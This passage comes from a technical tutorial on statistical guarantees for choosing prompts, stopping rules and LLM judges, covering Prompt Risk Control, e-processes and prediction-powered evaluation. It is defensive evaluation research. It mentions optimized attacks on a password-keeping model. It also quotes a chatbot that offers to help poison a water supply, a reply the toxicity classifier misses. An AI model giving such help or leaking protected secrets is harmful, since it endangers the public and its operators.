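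Schwarzer and Niekum identify another assumption, that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. In their test game, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimized attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none of these attacks 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 contains at least one 94% of the time. When a line is fitted only to ordinary prompts, the forecast doesn't account for the attacks and comes out too low. These rare attacks correspond to the ε in the proof about the largest loss, and assuming a straight tail amounts to assuming that no such ε exists.

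The problem also arises with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times as large as the evaluation set.

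One proposal is to fine-tune the model until its worst scores are easier to forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. But the training data included the rare kinds of prompt, so the results do not show that the forecasts would hold for a kind of prompt absent from training.

### Checking the fit

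The *generalized Pareto distribution* is a broader model that lets the company test the assumption of a straight tail. Among cases above a high threshold, it gives the share that exceed the threshold by more than y as (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ is the scale and ξ is the shape. The shape is positive for a heavy tail, negative for a tail with an upper limit, and 0 for a straight tail. The company can estimate ξ from its scores and see whether 0 is plausible.

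This test is weak with 1,000 queries. When the true ξ is 0 and k scores lie above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 1/√k, or 0.14 for the 50 highest scores. The test would usually not distinguish a tail with ξ = 0.14 from a straight line. Yet the score exceeded by one query in a million is 25σ above the threshold for that tail, compared with 11σ for the straight line.

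Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, recommends fixing the sample size in advance, testing goodness of fit and checking that ξ stays stable as the threshold moves. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a Qwen model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, and the fit passed the test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Toxicity scores also appeared heavy-tailed, with ξ around 1, even though they cannot exceed 1. After a transformation that removed this ceiling, ξ was close to 0 for most of the models.

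The company can also test a forecast directly by using 100 of its queries to predict the worst of the other 900. Repeating this over many random splits would reveal a tail that bends early, or a rare kind of query that appears a few times in the full set. But this tests the line only down to about one query in 1,000, and it can't reveal a kind of query that is missing from the full set.

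## Selecting prompts and reasoning budgets with risk bounds

To choose among its 20 prompts, the company has to combine an upper bound on the risk it cares about, a correction for the number of prompts, and a rule for picking one of the prompts that pass, all described in earlier sections. Zollo and colleagues combined them in a procedure called Prompt Risk Control, which they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Other researchers have since applied similar methods to larger pools of prompts and to deciding how long a model should reason before it answers.

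### Prompt Risk Control

A set of prompts P̂ is *(α, δ)-risk-controlling* if

P( R(p) ≤ α for every prompt p in P̂ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where R can be any risk for which the company can compute an upper bound. This is the guarantee of Learn then Test with prompts as the configurations.

In the first stage, the company runs the model with every prompt on every calibration query and scores the answers. It then computes an upper bound R⁺(p) for each of the K prompts, with failure probability δ/K, and certifies the prompts whose bound is below α. In the second stage, it deploys either the certified prompt that does best on another score, such as helpfulness, measured on the same data, or the prompt with the lowest bound. A prompt can be a combination of parts. Zollo and colleagues describe an organization that combines five instructions with five sample exchanges to make 25 candidates.

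The second stage doesn't depend on how the company computed R⁺, so the company can switch to another bound, such as a tighter one, without changing the rest of the procedure. Zollo and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound for the average loss, Berk-Jones bands for quantiles and the CVaR, and two-sided bands for the Gini coefficient and for differences between groups.

When there are several losses, they divide δ by the number of pairs of prompt and loss. A company with 20 prompts and separate limits on toxicity and refusals would test each pair at δ/40. This is stricter than necessary, because with the combined p-value from the section on hypothesis testing, the company can test each prompt at δ/20. Dividing by the number of pairs makes sense if the company wants to add up the bounds on different losses and limit the total.

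The calibration answers must also come from the same temperature setting, or mix of settings, that the company will use in deployment, since a bound computed at temperature 0 doesn't cover a chatbot that runs at 0.8.

### Three experiments from 2023

Zollo and colleagues tested the procedure on long-outdated models. The results are therefore evidence about the selection method, but the error rates are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

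The first experiment used only one prompt, so it tested the bounds without any selection. CodeLlama-7b wrote short Python programs for problems from the MBPP benchmark. It made ten attempts at each problem, and the loss was 0 if at least one attempt passed all the tests and 1 otherwise. In each of 100 trials, Zollo and colleagues computed bounds from 500 randomly chosen problems with δ = 0.05 and compared them with the average loss on the remaining problems. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound was close to the observed loss and tighter than Hoeffding's, whose margin at this sample size is 0.055 regardless of the losses.

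The bound applies to the risk that all ten attempts fail, so it can understate the risk for anyone who uses only the first. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success on every problem, all ten would fail on about 11% of problems, while the first alone would fail on 80%.

The chatbot experiment used both stages. Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts for Flan-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, on 3,500 user queries from a public Anthropic data set. The Detoxify classifier scored each answer on six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and the highest score was the loss. The limit was a loss of 0.05 at the 0.925 quantile, so at most 7.5% of answers could score above 0.05. A separate model scored how helpful the answers were.

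The prompt with the best helpfulness score broke the toxicity limit on held-out queries, while the most helpful of the certified prompts stayed within it. The two prompts are very similar. The first tells the chatbot to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly", and the second gives it a focus on "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind". Few people could tell from reading them that the first would break the limit. Zollo and colleagues describe only one draw of the calibration data, so the experiment shows that choosing by helpfulness alone can fail, but not how often it does.

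The large calibration set made the test less strict. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts and δ = 0.05, the exact binomial test passes a prompt if at most about 6.3% of 3,500 answers score above 0.05. With the company's 1,000 queries, the cutoff would be about 5.2%. The Berk-Jones band that Zollo and colleagues used gives a somewhat stricter cutoff in both cases, because it covers all quantiles at once.

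In the third experiment, Falcon-40B summarized patients' medical questions for doctors. The loss was 1 minus ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human summary's wording the model reproduces in the same order. Zollo and colleagues used 500 questions and required the losses to have a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33, so that they would not fall too unevenly on patients. Among the prompts that met this limit, they chose the one with the best average ROUGE-L. It had more equal losses but a lower average score than the prompt with the best ROUGE-L overall.

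Part of such a trade-off can come from the Gini coefficient, which falls when every loss rises by the same amount. Suppose one prompt has an average loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 0.36, and a second prompt raises the loss on every summary by 0.10. The second prompt's coefficient is 0.30, which meets the limit of 0.33 even though the prompt is worse for every patient.

### Limits of the guarantee

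Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the certified set may be empty. In their tests on two collections of news articles, Llama 2 7B's summaries had ROUGE-L scores of only about 0.15 to 0.20, so the average loss was at least 0.80, and the bounds on the tail were too close to 1 to be informative. They suggest that an organization in this position may need to improve the model before deploying it.

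If the set is empty, the company can still report the lowest of the K bounds and decide whether that level of risk is tolerable, because the bounds for all K prompts hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Fixed-sequence testing does not allow this, since it certifies prompts only for the value of α that the company fixed beforehand.

The usefulness of the guarantee also depends on how well the loss measures quality or harm. Zollo and colleagues concede that ROUGE and similar scores capture the quality of a text poorly. Detoxify, which supplies the toxicity score, rates the answer without the query. In one of their sample exchanges, a user asks for the best way to poison a large water supply, and the chatbot offers to help and asks what kind of poisoning the user has in mind. The reply contains no threat or insult, so a classifier that sees only the reply may well rate it as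 harmless. A valid bound on the toxicity score would then not limit the actual danger.

Finally, the guarantee does not extend to each user. Even if the chatbot meets its limit, up to 75,000 answers in a million can have a toxicity score above 0.05, and some may score close to 1. Zollo and colleagues suggest bounding more extreme quantiles, which would reduce the share of people without protection, but they add that nobody would know who those people are. If the same kinds of users keep receiving the worst answers, a limit on the overall quantile won't reveal it.

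### Testing prompts on a reliability graph

With 20 prompts the Bonferroni correction costs little, but automatic prompt generators can easily produce hundreds. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a method for larger pools, reliability graph-based Pareto testing, which uses prior opinions about which prompts are likely to be reliable. It extends the Pareto testing described earlier and also splits the calibration data in two:

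1. On the first part, keep only the prompts on the Pareto frontier, for example for length and accuracy.
2. Give each remaining prompt a reliability score that combines its p-value on the first part with prior opinions about pairs of prompts. Arrange the prompts in levels, from most to least reliable.
3. Draw arrows from each level to the next, linking every prompt to those on the level above that best predict its reliability.
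4. On the second part, test the prompts level by level. When a prompt fails, drop all the prompts that descend from it and continue along the other branches.

Ordinary Pareto testing stops at the first failure, whereas on a graph one unlucky result ends only part of the search.

Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the method with 100 prompts that ask an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whether a movie review is positive or negative. The aim was to find the shortest prompt with an error rate of at most 20%, since providers charge by the token (a word or part of a word). Each part of the calibration data contained 1,000 reviews. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the prior opinions by judging which of two prompts was more likely to produce a correct answer. Over 100 random splits of the data, the graph method consistently found shorter certified prompts than Learn then Test or ordinary Pareto testing.

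Poor guidance from GPT-4 Turbo would make the search less efficient, but it could not invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee is weaker than Prompt Risk Control's because it limits only the false discovery rate, here to 10%. If a user picks one of the certified prompts, such as the shortest, that prompt may be unacceptable more than 10% of the time.

This is a concern in the movie-review example because Farzaneh and Simeone expect shorter prompts to be less reliable. A company that wants protection for the one prompt it deploys could use the same prior opinions to build a graph for sequential graphical testing, which controls the family-wise error rate.

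### Stopping rules for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the user pays for every token. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give an example in which Qwen3-32B calculates a person's age ten years from now. The correct answer was 109. When they interrupted the model and requested an immediate answer, it gave 99 at the start, 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384 and 109 after 512. It kept reasoning until 1,060 tokens, and its answer was the same at every later check. A budget of 512 tokens would therefore have produced the correct answer with about half the tokens, but a budget of 256 would have produced a wrong one.

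The configuration to be chosen here is a stopping rule, which can be a fixed token budget or a threshold on a signal such as the model's confidence in its provisional answer. The right threshold is hard to guess because the same value can lead to different error rates across signals, models and tasks. In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the user therefore specifies a tolerable risk, and the method uses calibration data to find the threshold.

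They use two thresholds. The model stops at the upper one when it is confident enough, and the risk is that its answer is wrong. It stops at the lower one when its confidence is not growing fast enough, which saves tokens on questions it would probably never solve. The lower threshold rises along an S-shaped curve as the model uses up its budget. The risk in this case is giving up on a question too early. If the model stops at step t out of a possible T, the loss is

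(number of steps from t to T at which its answer would be correct) / (T − t + 1).

This loss can be much smaller than the harm to the user. Suppose the model gives up at the first of ten steps, and its answer would have become correct only at the tenth. The loss is 0.1, although the user misses a correct answer. A rule that did this on half of all questions would have a risk of 5%.

To set a threshold, Wang and colleagues add Hoeffding's margin to each candidate's average loss, keep the candidates whose total is within the limit, and choose the one that wastes the fewest reasoning steps. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using only 50 for calibration. Over 40 random splits, the risk on the other problems often exceeded the limit when thresholds were chosen without the margin, especially for the lower threshold, but stayed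 below the limit with it.

Such a small sample makes the margin very wide. For 50 problems and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.17, so the method cannot certify any limit below 17%, even if the model makes no mistakes. In a further test with as few as 8 problems, the margin at the same δ would be 0.43. For the upper threshold, where each loss is 0 or 1, the exact binomial bound is only 5.8% after 50 problems without an error.

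The experiments also lack a proven guarantee, because Hoeffding's margin is valid only for a single candidate fixed in advance, and Wang and colleagues searched many thresholds and several signals without correcting for the search. They note that a correction is possible. Fixed-sequence testing would remove the need to correct for searching the thresholds of a single signal, but choosing the best of four signals would still require a correction. Dividing δ by four would widen the margin from 0.17 to 0.21.

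Wang and colleagues also assume that the risk changes in only one direction as the threshold increases. This may fail on a single question, as in the age calculation, where the model's answer went from 99 to 112 to 119 before reaching 109. The assumption is about the average risk over all questions, where such reversals may cancel out, but a small calibration set cannot confirm that they do.

They set the upper threshold first and the lower one afterwards, which they describe as less rigorous than testing pairs of thresholds. Suppose the model answers 100 questions at the upper threshold and 10 of the answers are wrong. If the lower threshold then removes 18 of the 90 correct answers but only 1 of the wrong ones, 9 of the remaining 81 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to 11%. This can happen only when the risk is the share of errors among answered questions. They define the loss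 as a share of all questions, so errors at the upper threshold cannot become more common when the model gives up on some questions earlier.

### Fixed budgets against learned rules

Dong and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties. They limit the share of all questions that the model would answer correctly with full reasoning but gets wrong because it stops early. The drop in accuracy is at most this share, and it can be smaller because stopping early sometimes keeps a correct answer that the model would later have changed to a wrong one.

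Dong and colleagues compare a fixed token budget with a learned rule, which checks the provisional answer at up to 14 points and stops when a small classifier predicts that stopping is safe. Both rules have settings that range from cautious to aggressive, so they apply fixed-sequence testing to the settings, with exact binomial p-values. To choose between the two rules, they test each at δ/2 and deploy the certified rule that uses the least compute. If no certified rule uses less compute than full reasoning, the model reasons to the end. The procedure applies Learn then Test, so its guarantee covers the final choice and does not require the risk to be monotone.

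Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with a 5% limit on lost answers and δ = 0.05, the fixed budget saved an average of 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%. Choosing between them on the calibration data saved 23.7%. Savings differed widely between tasks. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, which has school arithmetic problems, the learned rule saved 50.6% and the fixed budget 33.6%. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the learned rule saved 19.2% and the fixed budget 33.4%.

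The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro largely because the models get 18 to 41% of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early on these questions saves tokens and cannot lose a correct answer. The 5% limit therefore applies only to the errors that early stopping adds, not to all the model's wrong answers.

The method needs at least 59 calibration questions to certify any early stopping at these settings, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Choosing between the two kinds of rule raises the minimum to 72, because each is tested at δ/2. On one benchmark with 99 calibration questions, a rule could lose one correct answer and still pass at δ = 0.05, but at δ/2 it could lose none. The selected rule therefore saved only 7.6% of tokens with Qwen3-32B, whereas the learned rule would have saved 19.2% if tested alone.

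The choice of bound mattered even more. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact test with Hoeffding's inequality, the learned rule's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%. Hoeffding's inequality cannot certify a 5% limit with fewer than 600 questions, even if none is lost, and only GSM8K had that many. Keeping the exact test but adding a Bonferroni correction across all 101 thresholds reduced the saving to 13.8%.

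A certified rule is valid only for the kind of question used in calibration. When Dong and colleagues moved fixed budgets from one benchmark to another, the share of lost answers exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases, and recalibrating on the new benchmark brought it back under the limit in all of them.

### The cost in calibration data

The table compares the experiments. The last column gives the type of error that the procedure controls.

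| Candidates | Bounded risk | Calibration examples | Error control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for writing code | Average failure rate over ten attempts | 500 | One bound, no selection |
| 20 chatbot prompts | Toxicity at the 0.925 quantile | 3,500 | Any unacceptable prompt certified |
| Prompts for medical summaries | Gini coefficient of the loss | 500 | Any unacceptable prompt certified |
| 100 prompts for movie reviews | Error rate | 2,000, in two halves | False discovery rate |
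| Thresholds on four reasoning signals | Wrong early answers, or giving up too early | 50 | No correction for the search |
| Fixed budgets and learned stopping rules | Correct answers lost by stopping early | 99 to 660 | Any unacceptable rule certified |

Comparing prompts takes more computation than comparing stopping rules, and the difference is larger than the number of examples suggests. Each new prompt requires a new answer to every query. Adding one to the company's list would require another 1,000 answers, and the chatbot experiment needed 70,000 answers and as many toxicity scores. Stopping rules can all be evaluated on the same data. Dong and colleagues let the model reason to the end once per question and recorded its provisional answers along the way. From these records they could work out what each of the 101 thresholds of the learned rule would have done, and testing another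 threshold would require no new answers.

The learned rule needs its own training data, which came from 348 to 500 further questions in these experiments. When it beat the fixed budget, the extra tokens it saved matched the tokens spent collecting these data after about 2,200 to 5,200 requests. That calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining the correct answers. Mathematics benchmarks come with an answer key, and one correct answer per question is enough to grade every stopping rule. The company has no such key for customer-service replies, so its reviewers would have to read and score all 20,000 answers.

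## Fewer human labels: sequential tests and automatic judges

Scoring all 20,000 answers would waste much of the reviewers' time. A prompt that fails on 15 of its first 50 queries is very unlikely to meet a 10% limit, and one that fails on 5 of its first 400 almost certainly meets it. The company can stop scoring a prompt's answers once the evidence is clear, or have a language model score most of the answers. Either shortcut can invalidate the bounds in the earlier sections unless the company changes how it computes them.

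### Why repeated checks invalidate a p-value

The guarantee for a p-value holds at a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose a prompt's true failure rate is just above 10%. The company computes a p-value after every 100 queries and plans to certify the prompt as soon as the p-value is 0.05 or less. Each check has a 5% chance of wrongly certifying the prompt, but the chance that at least one of ten checks does so is about 17%, by the normal approximation. As Farzaneh and Simeone point out, this chance tends to 1 if the checks continue without limit.

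Pooling separate batches is also difficult, because the product of p-values from two independent batches is not itself a p-value. For a prompt whose true risk equals the limit, the product can be 0.05 or less 20% of the time, when a valid p-value would be that low at most 5% of the time.

A Bonferroni correction over ten planned checks would restore the guarantee, but the company could not add an eleventh check if the evidence was still unclear.

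### E-values and e-processes

An *e-value* is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, an e-value reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so rejecting the null hypothesis when the e-value is at least 20 gives a test with δ = 0.05.

The gambler from the section on average loss can produce such a statistic if she bets only against the hypothesis that the prompt is unacceptable, R > α. Her capital starts at E₀ = 1, and each loss Lᵢ changes it to

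Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ · (1 + νᵢ(α − Lᵢ)).

As before, the stake νᵢ depends only on the earlier losses. It must stay between 0 and 1/(1 − α) so her capital can't become negative even after a loss of 1. If R > α, each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, and so does her capital after any fixed number of queries.

With α = 0.10 and a constant stake of 0.5, five queries might go as follows:

| Query | Loss | Multiplier | Capital |
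|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

At this stake, one complete failure cancels the gains from about 12 perfect answers. Her capital typically reaches 20 after about 130 queries if the prompt fails on 4% of them, and after about 300 if it fails on 6%. Her capital grows faster if she adapts the stake to earlier losses, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas do.

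Her capital over time is an *e-process*, which means that it is still an e-value if she uses the results so far to decide when to stop. When R > α, no bet has a positive expected gain, so no stopping rule can give her one either. Suppose she stops as soon as her capital reaches 1/δ, if it ever does. Her expected capital when she stops is at most 1, but it is also at least 1/δ times the probability that she reaches 1/δ, so that probability is at most δ.

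The company can therefore check after every answer and certify the prompt the first time the capital reaches 20. If the budget runs out when the capital is 8, the company can buy another 200 labels next month and continue from 8. The only restriction is that each new query must be drawn at random, regardless of what happened before, so reviewers can't skip a query because it looks hard.

This freedom makes the test stricter. If the capital has not reached 20 earlier, a prompt tested at a constant stake of 0.5 passes after 1,000 queries only if it has at most 70 failures, while the exact binomial test allows 84.

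### Adaptive Learn then Test

Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, use e-processes to decide which configurations deserve more testing. Their procedure works in rounds:

1. Give every candidate a capital of 1.
2. Choose one or more candidates to test, based on the capital of each so far.
3. Score their outputs on new data and update their capital. The other candidates keep theirs.
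4. For each candidate, compute the p-value 1/(highest capital so far), and apply a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate. Under Bonferroni with 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, this certifies a candidate once its capital has reached 400.
5. Stop when enough candidates have passed or the budget runs out. Otherwise return to step 2.

The probability of certifying any unacceptable candidate is at most δ, no matter how the user chooses candidates in step 2 or when the procedure stops, so choosing poorly only wastes labels.

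For step 2, Zecchin and colleagues use an "ε-greedy" rule. With probability 1 − ε, it picks the uncertified candidate with the most capital, and otherwise it picks an uncertified candidate at random. Certified candidates need no more tests, and the rule tests weak ones only occasionally, at random. The company could drop a prompt once its capital falls below some threshold, such as 0.1, but it would still have to divide δ by 20.

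Suppose that 5 of the company's prompts fail on 4% of queries and the other 15 fail on 15%. At a stake of 0.5, each good prompt needs about 260 answers to reach a capital of 400, while each bad prompt needs about 50 before its capital falls below 0.1. The total is around 2,050 scored answers instead of 20,000. Part of this saving arises because the original plan was generously sized. A fixed test with 300 answers per prompt would require 6,000 answers and certify each good prompt about 85% of the time, so the sequential method's advantage is closer to a factor of three.

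The procedure assumes new data in every round, but with Bonferroni the company can reuse its 1,000 queries for all the prompts. Each prompt has to go through the queries in the same preset order, with stakes that depend only on its own earlier losses. The probability that an unacceptable prompt would reach 400 at any point in the full list is then at most 1/400, so the bound holds wherever the company stops.

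Zecchin and colleagues tested the method on instructions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 20% limit on the error rate and δ = 0.10. A larger Llama model wrote the candidate instructions for various short text tasks. With ε = 0.25, the adaptive method found half of the acceptable instructions within 1,000 rounds, while random choice found less than 10%. The adaptive method also found shorter certified instructions at every accuracy target tested. In a second experiment, with 20 control policies for a simulated running robot, the share of acceptable policies found rose from 32% to 85% as the choices relied more on the accumulated evidence.

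Their version of ordinary Learn then Test also used p-values from e-processes and picked candidates at random, so the comparison measures the benefit of choosing candidates adaptively. They did not compare the method with a well-planned fixed test using exact binomial p-values, which would probably have done better than their baseline. Farzaneh and Simeone found a similar benefit in wireless scheduling with 20 configurations. The adaptive method needed about 335 rounds to certify half as many acceptable configurations as random choice did in 2,000 rounds.

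The greedy rule favors the safest prompts, which may not be the ones the company most wants to deploy. A company that prefers a more helpful prompt can test the most helpful ones first without weakening the guarantee.

### A judge's score is not a human score

A language model that scores answers, often called a *judge*, costs far less than a human reviewer. But a bound computed from its scores applies to the average score the judge would give, which can differ from the reviewers' average.

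For pass/fail scores the difference depends on two error rates. Let t be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is R, the judged failure rate is

R_J = f + (t − f)·R.

Suppose t = 60%, f = 2% and a prompt fails on 12% of queries. The judged failure rate is then 9.0%. With 10,000 judged answers, the 95% upper bound would be about 9.4%, so the company would certify a prompt that exceeds its 10% limit. Collecting more judged answers would make this mistake more likely.

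Much larger errors occur in practice. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) compares a judge's decisions with human consensus on 200 sampled outputs from each of two video question-answering data sets. The judge's instructions included a few example decisions. When at most half of these examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. When most were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% of outputs on one data set and 83.0% on the other, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human rates.

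On the first data set, the failure rate was therefore 14% according to the judge and 43.5% according to humans. An exact 95% upper bound computed from the judge's 200 decisions would be about 19%, less than half the human figure. The judge also agreed poorly with humans on individual outputs. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.17 and 0.36 for the judge and the humans, compared with 0.69 among the humans. So even a judge whose average acceptance rate matches that of humans may accept outputs that they would reject.

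### Moving the limit to allow for the judge's errors

If the company knew t and f, it could convert α, its limit on the human failure rate, into a limit on the judged failure rate, α′ = f + (t − f)·α. For the judge that flags 60% of failures, α′ is 7.8%, so the prompt with a judged rate of 9.0% would fail.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate t and f from a small set of answers that people have also scored. They then lower the cutoff to allow for errors in the estimates. For δ = 0.05, a prompt passes if its judged failure rate is below

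α′ − 1.645·√( α′(1 − α′)/n_J + α²·t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

with estimates in place of t and f. Here n_J is the number of judged answers, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human-scored set.

Suppose reviewers score 200 answers and find 12 failures. The judge flags 11 of these failures and 4 of the 188 acceptable answers. With 10,000 judged answers, the cutoff is 9.0%. It would be 10.6% if the same error rates were known exactly. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate these rates the "oracle gap".

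They say their method controls wrong certifications in finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that vanishes only as n_J, n₁ and n₀ grow. With 12 failures, this term could matter. If the judge flagged all 12, the formula would treat t as exactly 100% and make no allowance for error in that estimate. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor for rare failures and suggest using exact binomial bounds instead.

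They also warn against choosing a judge on the same data used to estimate its error rates, since the winner's curse applies to that choice too.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, a technique from 2023, corrects the judge's average directly. Suppose the company has n queries with both a human score Lᵢ and a judge's score Jᵢ, along with a larger set of queries that only the judge has scored. It assigns r of the judge-only queries to each human-scored query and computes

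qᵢ = (average judge's score on the r queries) + Lᵢ − Jᵢ.

The first term has expected value E[J], so it misestimates the human risk R by E[J] − R. The difference Lᵢ − Jᵢ has expected value R − E[J], which cancels this error. So E[qᵢ] = R, however biased the judge is.

For example, suppose reviewers find failures in 6% of 200 answers, while the judge flags 4% of the same answers and 4.5% of 2,000 others. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 4.5% + 6% − 4% = 6.5%. Both sets of queries must come from the same population, and the judge must stay the same.

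The values qᵢ are independent and bounded, so the gambler can bet on them instead of on the human scores. This gives a valid finite-sample test that doesn't need the normal approximation. But qᵢ can range from −1 to 2, so her stake must stay below 1/(2 − α), which is about 0.53 for α = 0.10. With human scores alone, it could be as high as 1.11.

### When a poor judge costs more labels

The correction always removes the bias, but it can increase the variance:

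Var(qᵢ) = Var(J)/r + Var(L − J).

With many judged answers the first term is small, so the correction reduces the variance only if Var(L − J) is below Var(L). For pass/fail scores, Var(L − J) is close to the share of answers on which the judge and the reviewers disagree, and Var(L) is close to the failure rate. Roughly, then, the judge has to disagree with the reviewers less often than the prompt fails. This is hard to achieve for a good prompt, because it rarely fails. When 6% of answers fail, a judge that approves everything provides no information, even though it agrees with the reviewers 94% of the time.

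The table assumes a true failure rate of 6%, a limit of 10% and ten judged answers per human label. The last column shows the approximate number of human labels needed for the gambler's capital to reach 20 with the best constant stake.

| Failures flagged (t) | Acceptable answers flagged (f) | Disagreement | Variance compared with human labels alone | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | No judge | – | – | 290 |
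| 90% | 2% | 2.5% | 44% lower | 180 |
| 60% | 2% | 4.3% | 15% lower | 230 |
| 60% | 10% | 11.8% | 121% higher | 450 |

The judge in the last row agrees with the reviewers on 88% of answers, but the company would need 160 more human labels if it used the judge this way. False alarms cause much of this increase, because acceptable answers greatly outnumber failures.

The method of Feng and colleagues has a similar weakness. They derive the condition under which it beats human labels alone in large samples:

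(t − f)² > [ α²·t(1 − t)/R + (1 − α)²·f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / ( R(1 − R) ).

With R = 6% and α = 10%, a judge with t = 90% meets this condition if f = 2% but not if f = 5%. In their experiments on toxic comments and on the safety of a chatbot's answers, the method with an accurate judge was much more likely to certify acceptable systems than human labels alone. Prediction-powered tests usually did better than this method, especially when the judge was poor.

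### R-AutoEval+

The company may not know how good its judge is until it has already paid for many human labels. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, address this with a method called R-AutoEval+, which learns how much to rely on the judge during the test. It multiplies both of the judge's terms by a weight ρ between 0 and 1:

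qᵢ(ρ) = ρ·(average judge's score on the r queries) + Lᵢ − ρ·Jᵢ.

This has an expected value of R for every ρ. With a weight of 0, the judge has no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. For the worst judge in the table, a weight of about 0.23 would make the variance 11% lower than with human labels alone, instead of 121% higher with the full correction.

The best weight is unknown, so the method uses several at once. In effect, it divides the initial capital equally among S gamblers, each using a different weight, and adds up their capital after each human label. Gamblers with better weights accumulate more capital and come to hold most of the total. The total is still an e-process, because each gambler plays a game with no expected gain when R > α. The probability of certifying an unacceptable configuration is therefore at most δ for any number of human labels and any judge.

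Park and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation that has a 10% failure rate, a 12% limit and ten judged answers per human label. Most of the capital ended up at weights near 0.9 when the judge was 99% accurate, near 0.5 at 90% accuracy, and near 0 at 70%.

They also prove that R-AutoEval+ needs no more human labels, on average, than the better of the two fixed choices, ignoring the judge or applying the full correction. But this result holds only in the limit as δ approaches 0, because each gambler starts with only 1/S of the capital. With S = 10, as in their experiments, and δ = 0.05, a single successful gambler would have to multiply her share by 200 instead of 20, which takes about 77% more labels. The actual increase is usually smaller, because gamblers with similar weights also do well. Still, Farzaneh and Simeone overstate the result when they describe the method as guaranteed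 to perform at least as well as testing with human labels alone.

Park and colleagues tested the method on two choices between language-model configurations. The first was how far to compress an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model by storing its weights with fewer bits. They looked for the smallest version that lost at most 10% in performance on the TriviaQA question set, with δ = 0.10. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge, and the number of labeled questions ranged from 100 to 300. They used fixed-sequence testing, starting with the least compressed version.

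When the judge ran at full precision or with about 6 bits per weight, R-AutoEval+ certified smaller versions of the model than either using the labels alone or always applying the full correction. With a judge compressed to about 4 bits, it did about as well as using the labels alone. The full correction sometimes led to a larger model than using the labels alone. Versions chosen by the judge's uncorrected scores exceeded the 10% limit, by a wider margin as the judge got worse.

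In the second experiment, they looked for the shortest acceptable prompt among 25 candidates, using 200 labeled examples, nine judged examples for each labeled one, and a Bonferroni correction. R-AutoEval+ found shorter prompts than both fixed choices, whether the judge was given one example or seven. They set each risk limit at the lowest level at which the full correction, with the best judge, could certify at least one prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the methods' relative efficiency than about how often a company with its own fixed limit would find an acceptable prompt.

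Farzaneh and Simeone report a larger saving in a simulation of wireless scheduling. With 80 labeled episodes per configuration, the full correction certified 94% of the acceptable configurations, while the labels alone certified 59%. R-AutoEval+ soon matched the full correction. But they constructed the judge's score as 0.9 times the true loss plus a constant for each configuration, so it was perfectly correlated with that loss, whereas a real judge makes errors that no constant can remove.

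The labels in the two language-model experiments came from benchmarks with reference answers. For customer-service replies, the human scores would come from reviewers who may disagree with one another, and the correction can only adjust the judge's average to match the reviewers' average.

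## Conformal risk control

Most of the guarantees so far hold with high probability over calibration sets. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected loss on the next query, averaged over calibration sets, but it needs far less data and a much simpler calculation. It works only when the configurations lie along one scale from risky to safe, so the company can use it to set a threshold after choosing a prompt, but not to choose among 20 unrelated prompts.

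### The setting and the rule

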